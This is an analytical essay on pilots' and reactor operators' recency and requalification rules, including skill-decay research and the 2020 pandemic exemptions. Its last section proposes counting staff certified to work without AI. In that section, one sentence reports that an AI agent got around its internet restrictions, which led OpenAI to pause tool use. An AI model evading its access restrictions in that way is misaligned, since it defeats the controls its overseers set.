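An earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, all of whom seem to be part of the same sample of 126. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers deviated by more than one dot on the approach display, the limit in the licensing standard, and would have failed that part of a real check. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the failures alone are not conclusive, but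 the captains' average errors were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

All 57 pilots had four simulator events a year. In the last two before the experiment, the long-haul captains had concentrated more on command decisions, while the first officers had done some manual flying. The captains may therefore have been short of manual flying practice in the simulator as well as on the line. The number of simulator sessions is thus a poor measure of how much a pilot has practised a particular skill.

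Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided differences between aircraft by testing 66 pilots from one Boeing 737 fleet. He and three colleagues published this doctoral research as a journal article in 2010. The pilots flew a simulated approach and missed approach in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Ebbatson compared the simulator data with each pilot's flying history.

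Ebbatson found that total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the previous month did correlate with performance, most strongly with how steadily the pilot held the airspeed (a correlation of −0.44, so more practice went with less variation). But practice explained only about a fifth of the differences between pilots in airspeed control. Poor speed control features in many accidents, including Asiana 214. Of the roughly 70 measures Ebbatson tested, 12 were significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

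The direction of cause is also uncertain. These pilots decided for themselves when to disconnect the autopilot, so the better ones may have chosen to fly by hand more often. This is less of a problem for Haslbeck and Hoermann's results, because the roster mostly determines how many landings a long-haul pilot makes.

Ebbatson's pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month, only three of them with an extended approach by hand. If they landed half of the 25 flights, they were making about 12 landings a month, far more than the rule requires. Judged only by their number of landings, they would all have seemed well practised, and the differences that Ebbatson found would have gone unnoticed.

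### Which skills survive

Flying without automation also involves knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are right. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested these mental skills separately from control of the aircraft in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, all paid volunteers with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, completed flights with different amounts of automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two practised with everything off.

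The pilots' hand control held up fairly well. During the arrival, pilots flying on raw data missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds and one altitude. These differences were not statistically significant, but with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been. Pilots did worse on the missed approach, which is busier. In one of its two hand-flown versions, they missed 12 of 32 speeds.

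Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was largely intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann found that it had eroded. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Casner and colleagues counted an error on the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations throughout the approach. A pilot can therefore lose precision without making an error by Casner's count. Ebbatson found that long-term manual experience affected how pilots moved the controls but not how accurately they followed the approach path.

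The same pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. All had learned to do this early in their training, but none still practised it. Only one of the 16 completed the whole task without an error. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon, but then seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

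Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument failures after switching off the system that would have announced them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who never checked the other altimeters all drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed display gave false readings, as happened briefly on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning sounded. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13. In response to the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power.

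Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was on made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation closely may maintain the mental skill, or inattentive people may both daydream more and navigate worse. A single test of 16 pilots can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, better monitoring on ordinary flights could replace some simulator practice.

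The main implication for rule-makers is that counting landings tracks practice of the skill that fades more slowly. A pilot could land three times a quarter for ten years without ever navigating by beacon or diagnosing a false altimeter reading.

### Familiar faults in unfamiliar forms

Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better with the three failures than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues thought the practice might cover only a few familiar failures. An experiment the year before had given them reason to suspect this.

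Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that they regularly met in training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced each emergency as training usually presented it, and also at a moment or in a form they did not expect. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the usual versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

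In the routine version, pilots only had to carry out a response they expected, so a pass shows less than the certificate suggests. The test still identifies pilots who can't do the procedure even when warned, and who therefore couldn't do it when surprised.

When candidates know a test's content in advance, a designer could measure how much this affects the pass rate by randomly giving some candidates the published version of a task and others a disguised version. If 98 per cent pass the published version and 70 per cent pass the disguised one, 70 per cent is the better estimate of how many would cope in a real failure.

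### Skill decay over time

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on the loss of trained skills without practice. The loss grew steadily with time, from almost nothing within a day of training to about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. After that long, the average person would perform at about the 8th percentile of the group when freshly trained. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which fits what Casner and colleagues saw in the 747 simulator.

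These figures do not transfer directly to pilots or operators. Many participants in such studies learned a task for the study, practised it for hours or days, and then stopped altogether, whereas airline pilots have years of practice and never stop completely. Practice beyond the point of first success also slows forgetting, so a meta-analysis of mostly short training probably overstates the loss in experienced staff.

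There is much less research on reactor operators. There seems to be no published experiment that tested licensed operators after time away from the control room and before any retraining. Psychologists have taught students to start up a simulated process plant and tested them some weeks later, but a student with a few hours' training is a poor substitute for an operator with a six-year licence.

Research on other skills suggests that nuclear operators are vulnerable to losing different skills from pilots. Their hardest work after a reactor trip is diagnosis, the kind of skill that fades faster, and a quiet shift at full power gives little practice in it. But written emergency procedures lead the crew from symptoms to actions, sparing them much of the recall that the 747 pilots failed at. Nobody can say how far the procedures make up for lost practice until someone tests operators after different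 lengths of time without it.

### Whether the windows are the right length

None of these experiments shows that 90 days is the right window for landings, a calendar quarter the right period for counting shifts, or 24 months the right length for a requalification cycle. To test these limits, researchers would have to compare people with different gaps since their last practice and find when too many fall below the standard. The pilot experiments instead compared different amounts of practice among people who were all still flying.

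In the best-known experiment with a real gap in flying, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots in instrument flying until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. According to Casner and colleagues' summary, well-learned hand control survived surprisingly well, but memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. They also see this lesson in the US rules for private pilots, who may go almost two years without flying before losing the right to fly alone in good weather, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments.

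The rules set a shorter limit for the more demanding kind of flying, but the experiment doesn't support the specific limits. It tested only one interval, four months, and mental skills had already declined by then. If anything, this result supports an instrument limit shorter than six months. The 90-day rule for carrying passengers covers takeoffs and landings, which depend heavily on hand control, the skill that lasted. Regulators may have had other reasons for a short limit there, since a bad landing leaves little time to recover and passengers have not agreed to the risk of flying with a pilot who is out of practice.

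Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tried to calculate how often pilots should practise. He assumed that skill falls exponentially without practice:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the skill just after practice, R(t) is the skill after time t, and λ is the rate of forgetting. He set the minimum acceptable level at 80 per cent of the starting level. He took the figure of about a 30 per cent loss in mental skills over four months from Casner and colleagues' 2014 paper.

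The 2014 paper does not report a 30 per cent loss of skill over four months, so a calculation from those figures is not evidence for the existing 90-day window. The calculation gives a λ of −ln(0.7) ÷ 4, or about 0.089 a month, and skill falls to 80 per cent after ln(1.25) ÷ 0.089, or about 2.5 months. That is 76 days, which is close to 90. The paper's pilots had not stopped flying, and had averaged 13 hours in the previous week. The four months, but not the 30 per cent, probably come from the 1971 experiment that the paper summarises.

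The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of skill loss. If skill fell by 15 per cent over four months instead, it would take about five and a half months to reach the same threshold. The threshold is also a convention, since nobody has shown that pilots are safe at 80 per cent of their best skill or unsafe at 75 per cent. The formula is reasonable, and a regulator could use it once someone had measured the rate.

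Leonidov also counted 73 accidents and incidents from 2010 to 2024 in which crews lost control in flight, and attributed 41 of them partly to weak manual skill. Leonidov's definition of weak manual skill includes delayed recognition of what the aircraft was doing, which better hand control might not have prevented. Accident counts like this show that skill matters, but regulators could base a recency window on them only if investigators also recorded when each pilot last practised and how often pilots with similar gaps flew without trouble.

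The requalification cycle is even harder to judge, because operators keep training throughout it. Researchers could test whether a crew can handle a broken steam line two years after last practising one, but whether a 24-month cycle works for the programme as a whole is too vague a question to test.

The FAA requires scientific evidence for quotas of manual-flying hours, a standard its 90-day landings rule would have trouble meeting. A rough limit is better than none when nobody knows the exact one, but that doesn't justify choosing 90 days over 60 or 120.

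### Why high pass rates cannot settle it

Nearly all pilots and nuclear operators pass their periodic tests, but this doesn't show that the rules keep them competent, partly because everyone tested in each industry has been under the same rule. If 99 per cent of pilots pass after working under a 90-day window, the same share might have passed under a 180-day window.

A pass mark also hides differences among those who pass. Ebbatson ran his experiment immediately after the pilots' annual proficiency check, which all of them had passed. An examiner then judged 22 per cent of them to be only "tolerable" at flying by hand, meaning that they were not necessarily endangering the aircraft but should not be an example to others. A second examiner, who independently graded 16 of the flights, agreed almost perfectly about which pilots were in the weaker group. Because the pilots had just spent hours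 in the simulator, they may have flown better than they would on an ordinary day.

The people most affected by a long gap may also be missing from the pass rate. A pilot who has been away for months retrains before the next check, and an operator whose licence has become inactive may have left the tested group. The pass rate then covers only people who stayed in practice and people whom instructors have already brought back to standard.

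Even without these problems, a study would need very large samples. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.3 per cent of licensed operators fail their periodic tests under the present rules, and that a longer window would double this to 0.6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 7,800 people in each group. The two groups together would outnumber the people who hold reactor operator licences in the United States.

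An organisation that records only "pass" or "fail", rather than scores, discards most of the information its tests could provide about skill loss. If researchers measured how closely pilots held the approach path, they could detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation with about 140 people in each group.

### A study that could

The simplest study of the landings rule would use existing simulator sessions. Long-haul pilots whose landing recency is about to lapse already go to a simulator for three takeoffs and landings. The airline could record the quality of each pilot's first landing, before any practice, and the number of days since the pilot last landed by hand. A few hundred sessions would give a rough curve of landing quality against days since the last manual landing.

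Pilots with long gaps since their last hand-flown landing may differ from other pilots in ways that affect their flying, such as having been ill. A stronger study would therefore assign the gaps at random. An airline could bring pilots to the simulator 30, 60, 90, 120 or 180 days after their last hand-flown landing. Those in the longer groups would work only as the monitoring pilot, or would need an exemption from the regulator. Five groups of 140 would require 700 pilots, so several airlines would probably have to take part.

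Each pilot would fly without a briefing. The session would include navigation without the map display and an unexpected fault, because a test of landing alone would miss the skills that fade fastest. Examiners would grade recordings without knowing how long each pilot had been away. The regulator would have to set the minimum acceptable performance before seeing the results, or it could choose a standard that happened to justify the existing rule.

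The analysis should look at the weakest pilots as well as the average. Suppose that freshly practised pilots' scores are normally distributed, with an average two standard deviations above the minimum. About 2.3 per cent of these pilots then score below the minimum. If a longer gap in practice lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the average is still well above the minimum, but the share of pilots below it rises to 6.7 per cent. The right recency window is the longest one that keeps this share below a level the regulator accepts.

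Nuclear plants could run a randomised trial within the rules. Operators have to practise some exercises only once every two years, so a plant could randomly choose the month in which each crew practises, say, a broken steam line. Later, it would give all the crews that exercise in the same week, without notice. Some would have practised it two months earlier and others 20 months earlier, and any difference in their scores would show how much skill fades over that time. A plant has only about six crews, so dozens of plants would need to follow the same plan. Owners of several plants already have the simulators, scenarios and evaluators to start such a trial.

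## Bringing lapsed staff back to standard

A pilot who misses the recent-landings minimum keeps the licence but cannot use it on airline flights. A reactor operator who works too few shifts also keeps the licence but loses the right to use it. Both can requalify quickly, the pilot by demonstrating their skills to an examiner and the operator by working under supervision. These procedures suit workplaces where only a few people lapse at a time. When the pandemic grounded most airliners in 2020, regulators had to decide what to do about pilots across the industry who had stopped practising.

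### The pilot's three landings

Under 14 CFR 121.439(b), in the current eCFR text, the pilot's return goes like this:

1. The pilot meets any other training and checking requirements that have fallen due.
2. With a check pilot supervising, the pilot makes at least three takeoffs and three landings in the right type of aircraft, or in a full flight simulator of at least Level B.
3. At least one takeoff includes a simulated failure of the most critical engine.
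4. At least one landing follows an approach on the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams mark the path to the runway, down to the lowest minimum the airline may use. The minimum is the point at which the crew must be able to see the runway or abandon the approach.
5. At least one landing ends in a full stop.
6. The check pilot certifies that the pilot is proficient and qualified, and may first ask for any extra manoeuvres needed to be sure of that.

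A pilot who goes to the simulator on day 89 needs only a qualified colleague in the other seat and three ordinary takeoffs and landings. On day 91, the same pilot needs a harder session that includes an engine failure and a low approach, and it requires a check pilot, of whom there are fewer.

At an airline that uses autoland in fog, the approach to the lowest minimum may involve little manual flying, since paragraph (b), like paragraph (a), doesn't require the pilot to turn off the autopilot. The engine failure is a better test of handling. The rule doesn't specify the speed at which the engine fails, but Flying describes the exercise as a "V1 cut", a failure that comes too late for the aircraft to stop on the runway.

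The steps are the same after 91 days as after ten months. Requalifying usually takes longer after a long absence, though, because the pilot will also have missed a proficiency check or recurrent training, and step 1 then requires the longer requalification course.

### The operator's 40 hours

For reactor operators, 10 CFR 55.53(f) leaves the decision to the company that runs the plant. According to eCFR, the procedure is as follows:

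1. The company establishes that the operator's qualifications and status are current and valid. That should cover the requalification programme and the medical examination, which every licence holder must keep up whether or not they work shifts.
2. The operator completes at least 40 hours of shift duties under the direction of a reactor operator or senior reactor operator, in the position they are going to fill.
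3. During those hours the operator makes a complete tour of the plant and carries out all the required handovers between shifts.
4. An authorised representative of the company certifies all this, and the operator may resume licensed work.

Senior operators whose licence covers only fuel handling need one shift instead of 40 hours, and operators at research and other non-power reactors need six hours.

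The rule does not require anyone to grade the operator during the 40 hours, or the NRC to approve the return. The tour and the handovers show that its purpose is to update a returning operator on which equipment is out of service and what has changed, much of which an examination would miss.

Returning to active status also takes fewer hours than keeping it. An operator on 12-hour shifts has to work 60 hours a quarter to stay active, but needs only 40 hours to return, whether they have missed one quarter or eight. A company could therefore let the licences of its planners and trainers go inactive, keep them in the requalification programme, and recall each of them in about a week. This would be a cheap reserve, but these operators would have spent far less time in the control room than their active colleagues.

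### What the regulators relaxed in 2020

In March 2020 the FAA issued Exemption 18511, which gave airlines more time to complete recurrent training, checks and the landings pilots need to stay current. According to the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding COVID-19 Exemptions* (2020), it covered pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and check pilots. The FAA extended it three times that year. The airlines had wanted the first extension to run to September, but the FAA called that premature in *Exemption No. 18511A* (2020) and extended the exemption only to July.

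| Exemption | Issued (2020) | Covered requirements due by | Extra time for recent landings | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18511 | March | 31 May 2020 | 2 calendar months | 31 August 2020 |
| 18511A | 29 May | 31 July 2020 | 2 calendar months | 31 October 2020 |
| 18511B | 30 July | 30 September 2020 | 2 calendar months | 31 December 2020 |
| 18511C | 29 September | 31 December 2020 | 1 calendar month | 31 March 2021 |

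The FAA gave the extra time in calendar months, so its length depended on when in the month a pilot's 90 days ran out. A pilot whose 90 days ran out on 31 August had until 31 October, which was 61 more days. A pilot whose 90 days ran out on 1 August had the same deadline and got 91 more days. If that second pilot had made all three landings on 3 May, they could still have carried passengers on 31 October, 181 days after those landings.

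The pilots' union ALPA complained that some airlines were in effect taking three months. In *Exemption No. 18511B* (2020), the FAA replied that it had understood this from the start and had kept calendar months for consistency with its other relief. The same document fixed an oversight that might have caused a captain who used the relief to lose the airline captains' exemption from the general recency rule. The FAA added the missing exemption four months after the first one.

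By autumn, airlines were flying more, so pilots had more chances to land. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18511C* (2020) cut the extra time for landings to one month but left it at three months for training and checks, including the one month the rules already allowed. Pilots whose landings were due in September kept their two months, so they had the same 30 November deadline as pilots due in October. The FAA also extended a parallel exemption for charter and commuter operators, according to AviationPros' *FAA Grants NATA Extension of Existing Relief and New Check Airman Exemption*.

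An airline that wanted the relief had to send the FAA a letter of intent, get its inspector's authorisation, and submit a safety risk assessment with a plan for keeping its crews proficient. It had to revise the plan with each extension. A pilot could use the extra months only once for each training or checking requirement. A pilot who missed the extended deadline for a check had to go through requalification training.

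In Europe the decision lay with national authorities, which could grant exemptions of up to eight months that reduced the number of landings, lengthened the 90 days or did both (EASA, 2020). EASA issued no standard exemption because it thought no single strategy would suit every airline. It expected authorities to help only airlines that had shown both a need and adequate safeguards, and to refuse if neither pilot on a flight had flown in the previous 90 days, even for experienced crews. The 180-day limit on an individual pilot, discussed with the landings rule, was about as long as the longest gap allowed in the United States. EASA suggested how to pair and restrict pilots with such gaps, whereas the FAA left the safeguards to each airline's plan.

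The NRC had a different problem, because power reactors kept running and their operators kept working shifts. The tests created a risk of infection, since operators crowd into a small space and touch the same controls. In *Planned Actions Related to the Requirements for Operator Licensing*, a letter of 14 April 2020, the agency offered quick decisions on requests to delay the written examination and operating test and to extend a requalification programme past two years. A plant had to promise to provide other training and evaluation in the meantime and to keep correcting weak performance in the control room. The delay could last until 90 days after the emergency ended or 31 December 2020, whichever came first.

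The letter offered no such relief from the shift minimum at power plants. It did let operators at research and test reactors, many of which had shut down, replace their four hours a quarter with alternatives such as refresher training on procedures. The NRC therefore postponed examinations but kept the practice requirement for power plants, while the FAA had to relax both requirements.

Few plants may have needed to delay operator requalification. The NRC's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2020) lists 15 exemptions for August 2020. Twelve dealt with training for security staff, two with limits on working hours and one with operator requalification. The Point Beach plant in Wisconsin received the requalification exemption 22 days after applying. It had also received one of the working-hours exemptions that month, so it could extend staff hours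 while postponing operator tests.

From November the agency required more detail. Under the NRC's *Updated Planned Actions Related to Certain Requirements* (2020), a plant had to explain how the pandemic prevented the tests and give the dates of its last tests and the ones it was postponing. The relief was available until the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses*.

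### Whether returning crews made more errors

ALPA told the FAA in July 2020 that data proved inadvertent errors were rising because pilots had too few chances to fly. In September it reported an increase across the system. It also alleged that airlines' software could not track the extended deadlines, that unqualified pilots were flying passengers as a result, and that some airlines had extended the same pilots' deadlines for completing landings more than once. The FAA answered that it was "not aware of any systemic data" showing an unacceptable risk, and that airlines must keep accurate records whatever software they use.

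Neither side's position is strong. The union connected some of the reports to new distractions in the cockpit, which could cause errors even in a pilot who had flown the day before. But the FAA's reply shows only that nobody had brought it a convincing analysis. Airlines using the relief had records of each pilot's landing dates, and many also had recorded flight data. Comparing the approaches of pilots who had used the extra months with those of pilots who had not would have provided better evidence than either statement.

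IATA reported that unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up close to the runway, rose from 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 in May 2020. Lack of practice is one possible explanation. Another is light traffic, which lets controllers offer shortcuts that leave crews less distance to descend and slow down. The May figure also comes from a month with very few flights.

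The clearest case is from Indonesia, where a Lion Air Airbus A330 (PK-LEG) briefly left the runway after landing at Medan in September 2020. According to press reports of the preliminary findings, one pilot had flown less than three hours in the previous 90 days and the other had not flown since February. *Pilot recency when normal rating validity requirements are relaxed*, a safety note from the Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a British professional body, says investigators asked the regulator to write guidance for airlines using the relief or to make the airline follow ICAO's. The recommendation shows that the regulator had relaxed the rule without explaining how airlines could use the relief safely, but not that more practice would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

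There is even less evidence on reactor operators. The NRC's *Initial Lessons Learned Report* (2021) counts about 200 pandemic exemptions of all kinds and says the agency never lowered its standard for granting them. But it reviews how the staff handled the paperwork and does not compare operators who took their tests late with those who took them on time.

### How long a lapsed pool takes to restore

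All the figures in this example are assumed. An airline has 600 lapsed pilots, and each needs one four-hour simulator session. They train in pairs, so the airline has to run 300 sessions. Its three simulators can each run five sessions a day, or 15 in all, so it could clear the backlog in 20 days.

Each session also needs an instructor who is a check pilot, and only 10 are still current. If each can give four sessions a week, they manage 40 a week between them, and the 300 sessions take 7.5 weeks. In general:

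weeks needed = sessions ÷ the smaller of (simulator sessions per week, instructor sessions per week)

Here the three simulators could provide 105 sessions a week, but the instructors can teach only 40, so the simulators are idle for more than 60 per cent of their available time. A fourth simulator would not return anyone to standard sooner. The airline would need 27 instructors to use the existing three fully.

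Suppose the airline has 10 lapsed instructors besides the 600 pilots. Requalifying them takes five of the first week's 40 sessions. If they start teaching in the second week, the airline can run 80 sessions a week and finish in about 4.3 weeks instead of 7.5. Requalifying them last would lose most of that benefit.

Instructors need more than recent landings, because someone must also periodically observe check pilots at work. The first FAA exemption covered these observations, and in December 2020 the agency extended the interval from 24 to 36 months for those due in 2021, according to AIN's *FAA Provides 12-Month Check Airman Extension* (2020). The extension is uncomfortable because the people certifying everyone else may go unobserved for up to three years, but an airline with no qualified check pilots could not requalify anyone.

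Keeping the pilots from lapsing would have been much quicker. Paragraph (a) of the landings rule requires no check pilot before day 90. If a pair could fly their six takeoffs and landings in an hour, the same three simulators, running 20 hours a day, could renew all 600 pilots' currency in five days. The airline would have to repeat this every 90 days until flights resumed, and each session would give the pilots little practice, but the instructors would stay free for people who needed teaching.

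At a nuclear plant, the number of places in the control room would limit how quickly inactive operators could return. If 12 operators each need four 12-hour shifts to pass 40 hours, and each of the two daily shifts has room for two of them, the plant needs 48 places and has four a day, so the process takes 12 days. The plant also needs active operators to direct those returning. If a reactor shut down for so long that everyone became inactive, there might be no one to supervise the first operators to return, which may be one reason the NRC gave research reactors a way to keep their operators active.

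A lapsed certificate is therefore still useful, since its holder can usually return to standard much faster than an employer could train a newcomer. How useful it is depends on how long the holder must wait to requalify. In the airline example, 80 pilots return in the first week and the last of the 600 return nearly two months later, though their certificates are identical. A manager who needs 200 pilots within two weeks can restore only 160, even with 6,000 lapsed pilots to draw on.

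The weakest assumption is that one four-hour session is enough. It may be for someone who lapsed last month, but mental skills fade faster than handling, and a pilot away for a year may need several sessions. If a quarter of the 600 pilots needed three sessions each instead of one, the total would rise from 300 to 450 sessions and the wait from 7.5 weeks to more than 11.

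## Whether the rules fit work that AI now does

An organisation that has handed work to AI could adapt the aviation and nuclear rules. It would pick a function, such as fixing faults in its payment software, and test whether named employees could do it without AI. To stay certified, those who passed would have to do the work unaided a set number of times each quarter and retake the test every year or two. The organisation would then report its certified headcount, the number of people with a current certificate, as a sign of whether it could keep running if the AI stopped.

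### Who has proposed something similar

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites the pilots' landings rule and the reactor operators' shift minimum, and sets out what such rules should achieve where an automated system checks most of the work. In its approach, an organisation names an error that its staff must be able to catch, works out what evidence they would still have if the automated checker failed, and estimates whether their skill would last until new training took effect.

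A headcount goes beyond what they recommend, which is to measure how well people detect errors. They warn that the number of people assigned to checking doesn't show that every necessary skill is present. Their example is ICLR, an AI research conference, which more than doubled its reviewers between 2024 and 2025. Its area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, increased by only 32 per cent, so each handled about 14 submissions instead of 12. Counting only the reviewers would have missed this, so certified staff have to be counted separately for each function.

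Other researchers have proposed parts of the scheme. De la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a procedure for deciding whether to automate a role. It accounts for the loss of know-how and resilience, and one possible result is to keep people in the role. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, suggest that people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI. In their simulation, this preserved 92 per cent more human capability than the baseline. But they fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, including medicine and aviation, to a single published result, so the fit cannot test whether the model is right.

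### Why the number would be useful

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already reports how much of its work AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

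Neither figure shows how many staff could do the work unaided. A company where AI writes 80 per cent of the code may employ hundreds of people who could write it by hand, or hardly any. Publishing a certified headcount next to the AI's share of the work would show which is the case.

The AI might stop for reasons other than a technical fault. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause its most capable models' use of tools after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. A company that can keep essential work going by hand can cope better with such a pause. Switching to an older model or another supplier's would be enough for an ordinary outage, but it would not help if the company had lost confidence in AI's work generally or if a security flaw affected every model it could use.

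An AI that works well doesn't remove the need to count recent manual practice, and may increase it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation weighs the cost of keeping staff in practice against the harm from missed errors. The better the automated checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches, so the organisation spends less on skill. In their example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, and one with the weakest catches 86.8 per cent. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation catches 21.5 per cent and the second 75.0 per cent. The gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. These figures follow from assumed values, so they show that better AI can leave staff less skilled, but not how often this happens.

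### What happens to skill when AI does the work

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The paper compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

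This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that it isn't clear how patients came to be examined without AI in the later period, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which affects how much they find. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

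Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) doubt that the doctors lost skill, because two other measures did not fall significantly. But one of these, the average number of adenomas found per examination, fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The other measure, detection of advanced adenomas, did not change, which supports the critics better, although advanced adenomas were rare in both periods.

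Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway. Thirteen doctors did about 5,000 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved slightly, but the change was not significant.

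Mori also worked on the Polish study. He and his colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On their account, any loss may fade once doctors work unaided again. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

An organisation planning for a sudden interruption needs to know how staff would do in their first days without AI. The Norwegian "after" figure averages over about 170 examinations per experienced doctor, so a dip in performance over the first 20 would barely change it. The Polish study is closer to a sudden interruption, but its evidence is weaker. Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concluded that research on doctors' use of AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on it is. After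 the Polish study, experts quoted by the technology news site The Decoder called for regular practice without AI, which seems a reasonable precaution while the size of the effect is unknown.

The experiments on programmers are more about people who may never acquire a skill than about people who lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers did two short tasks using a programming library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group was not significantly faster on the tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, with the widest gap on finding errors.

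Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the developers used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code averaged under 40 per cent, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. But these groups had four and seven people respectively, who chose for themselves how to use it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the main finding runs against his employer's commercial interest. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill.

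In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent users made games that met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well. All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers allowed for that.

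In the same study, chatbot users who knew more beforehand wrote better first versions, but weak and strong students who used agents handed in equally good work. An employer therefore cannot tell from AI-assisted output which staff could work unaided, and needs a separate test to count them.

None of this shows how fast an experienced programmer loses skill over months of letting AI write the code. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the evidence of deskilling in software engineering as industry data and self-reports, with no causal evidence yet. An organisation that set a practice interval for programmers today would be guessing, as regulators apparently were when they chose 90 days for pilots.

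### Work that keeps changing

Pilots still land airliners by hand much as they did in 1978, the year of the US landings rule. Work that AI does may change every month, as the firm changes its products or gives the AI another step, so a certificate issued in January could cover a process that no longer exists by June.

Nuclear plants deal with a slower version of this problem by keeping their training and simulators up to date. A firm could likewise draw its tests from the last quarter's real cases and let a certificate lapse when the process has changed substantially instead of on a fixed date.

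*Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes software engineers whose understanding is intact but out of date because the code has changed without them. They could diagnose a failure in code they worked out themselves but not in code that AI has since rewritten. A rule that counts only recent hours of programming would miss this, but the change history shows which parts of the code have changed since an engineer last worked on them.

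These remedies don't work for a service that the firm has always run with AI, because the firm has no manual method to test staff on. It would have to write one and try it out, and until then it would have no certified staff for that service.

### More work than any staff could do

Suppose an AI system answers 40,000 customer messages a week, and a trained person can answer 200. Replacing the system would take 200 people. A firm's 12 certified staff could answer 6 per cent of the messages, so their certificates may look pointless.

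But after a reactor trip, the crew's job is to keep the core cool, not to keep producing electricity by hand. The firm could define a similar minimum. If 2,000 of the 40,000 messages are urgent, such as reports of stolen bank cards, 10 people could handle them, and 12 would leave a small margin for illness. The firm would have to decide in advance which messages could wait, and publish that decision with the headcount. Otherwise a reader might take "12 certified staff" to mean that the whole service could continue.

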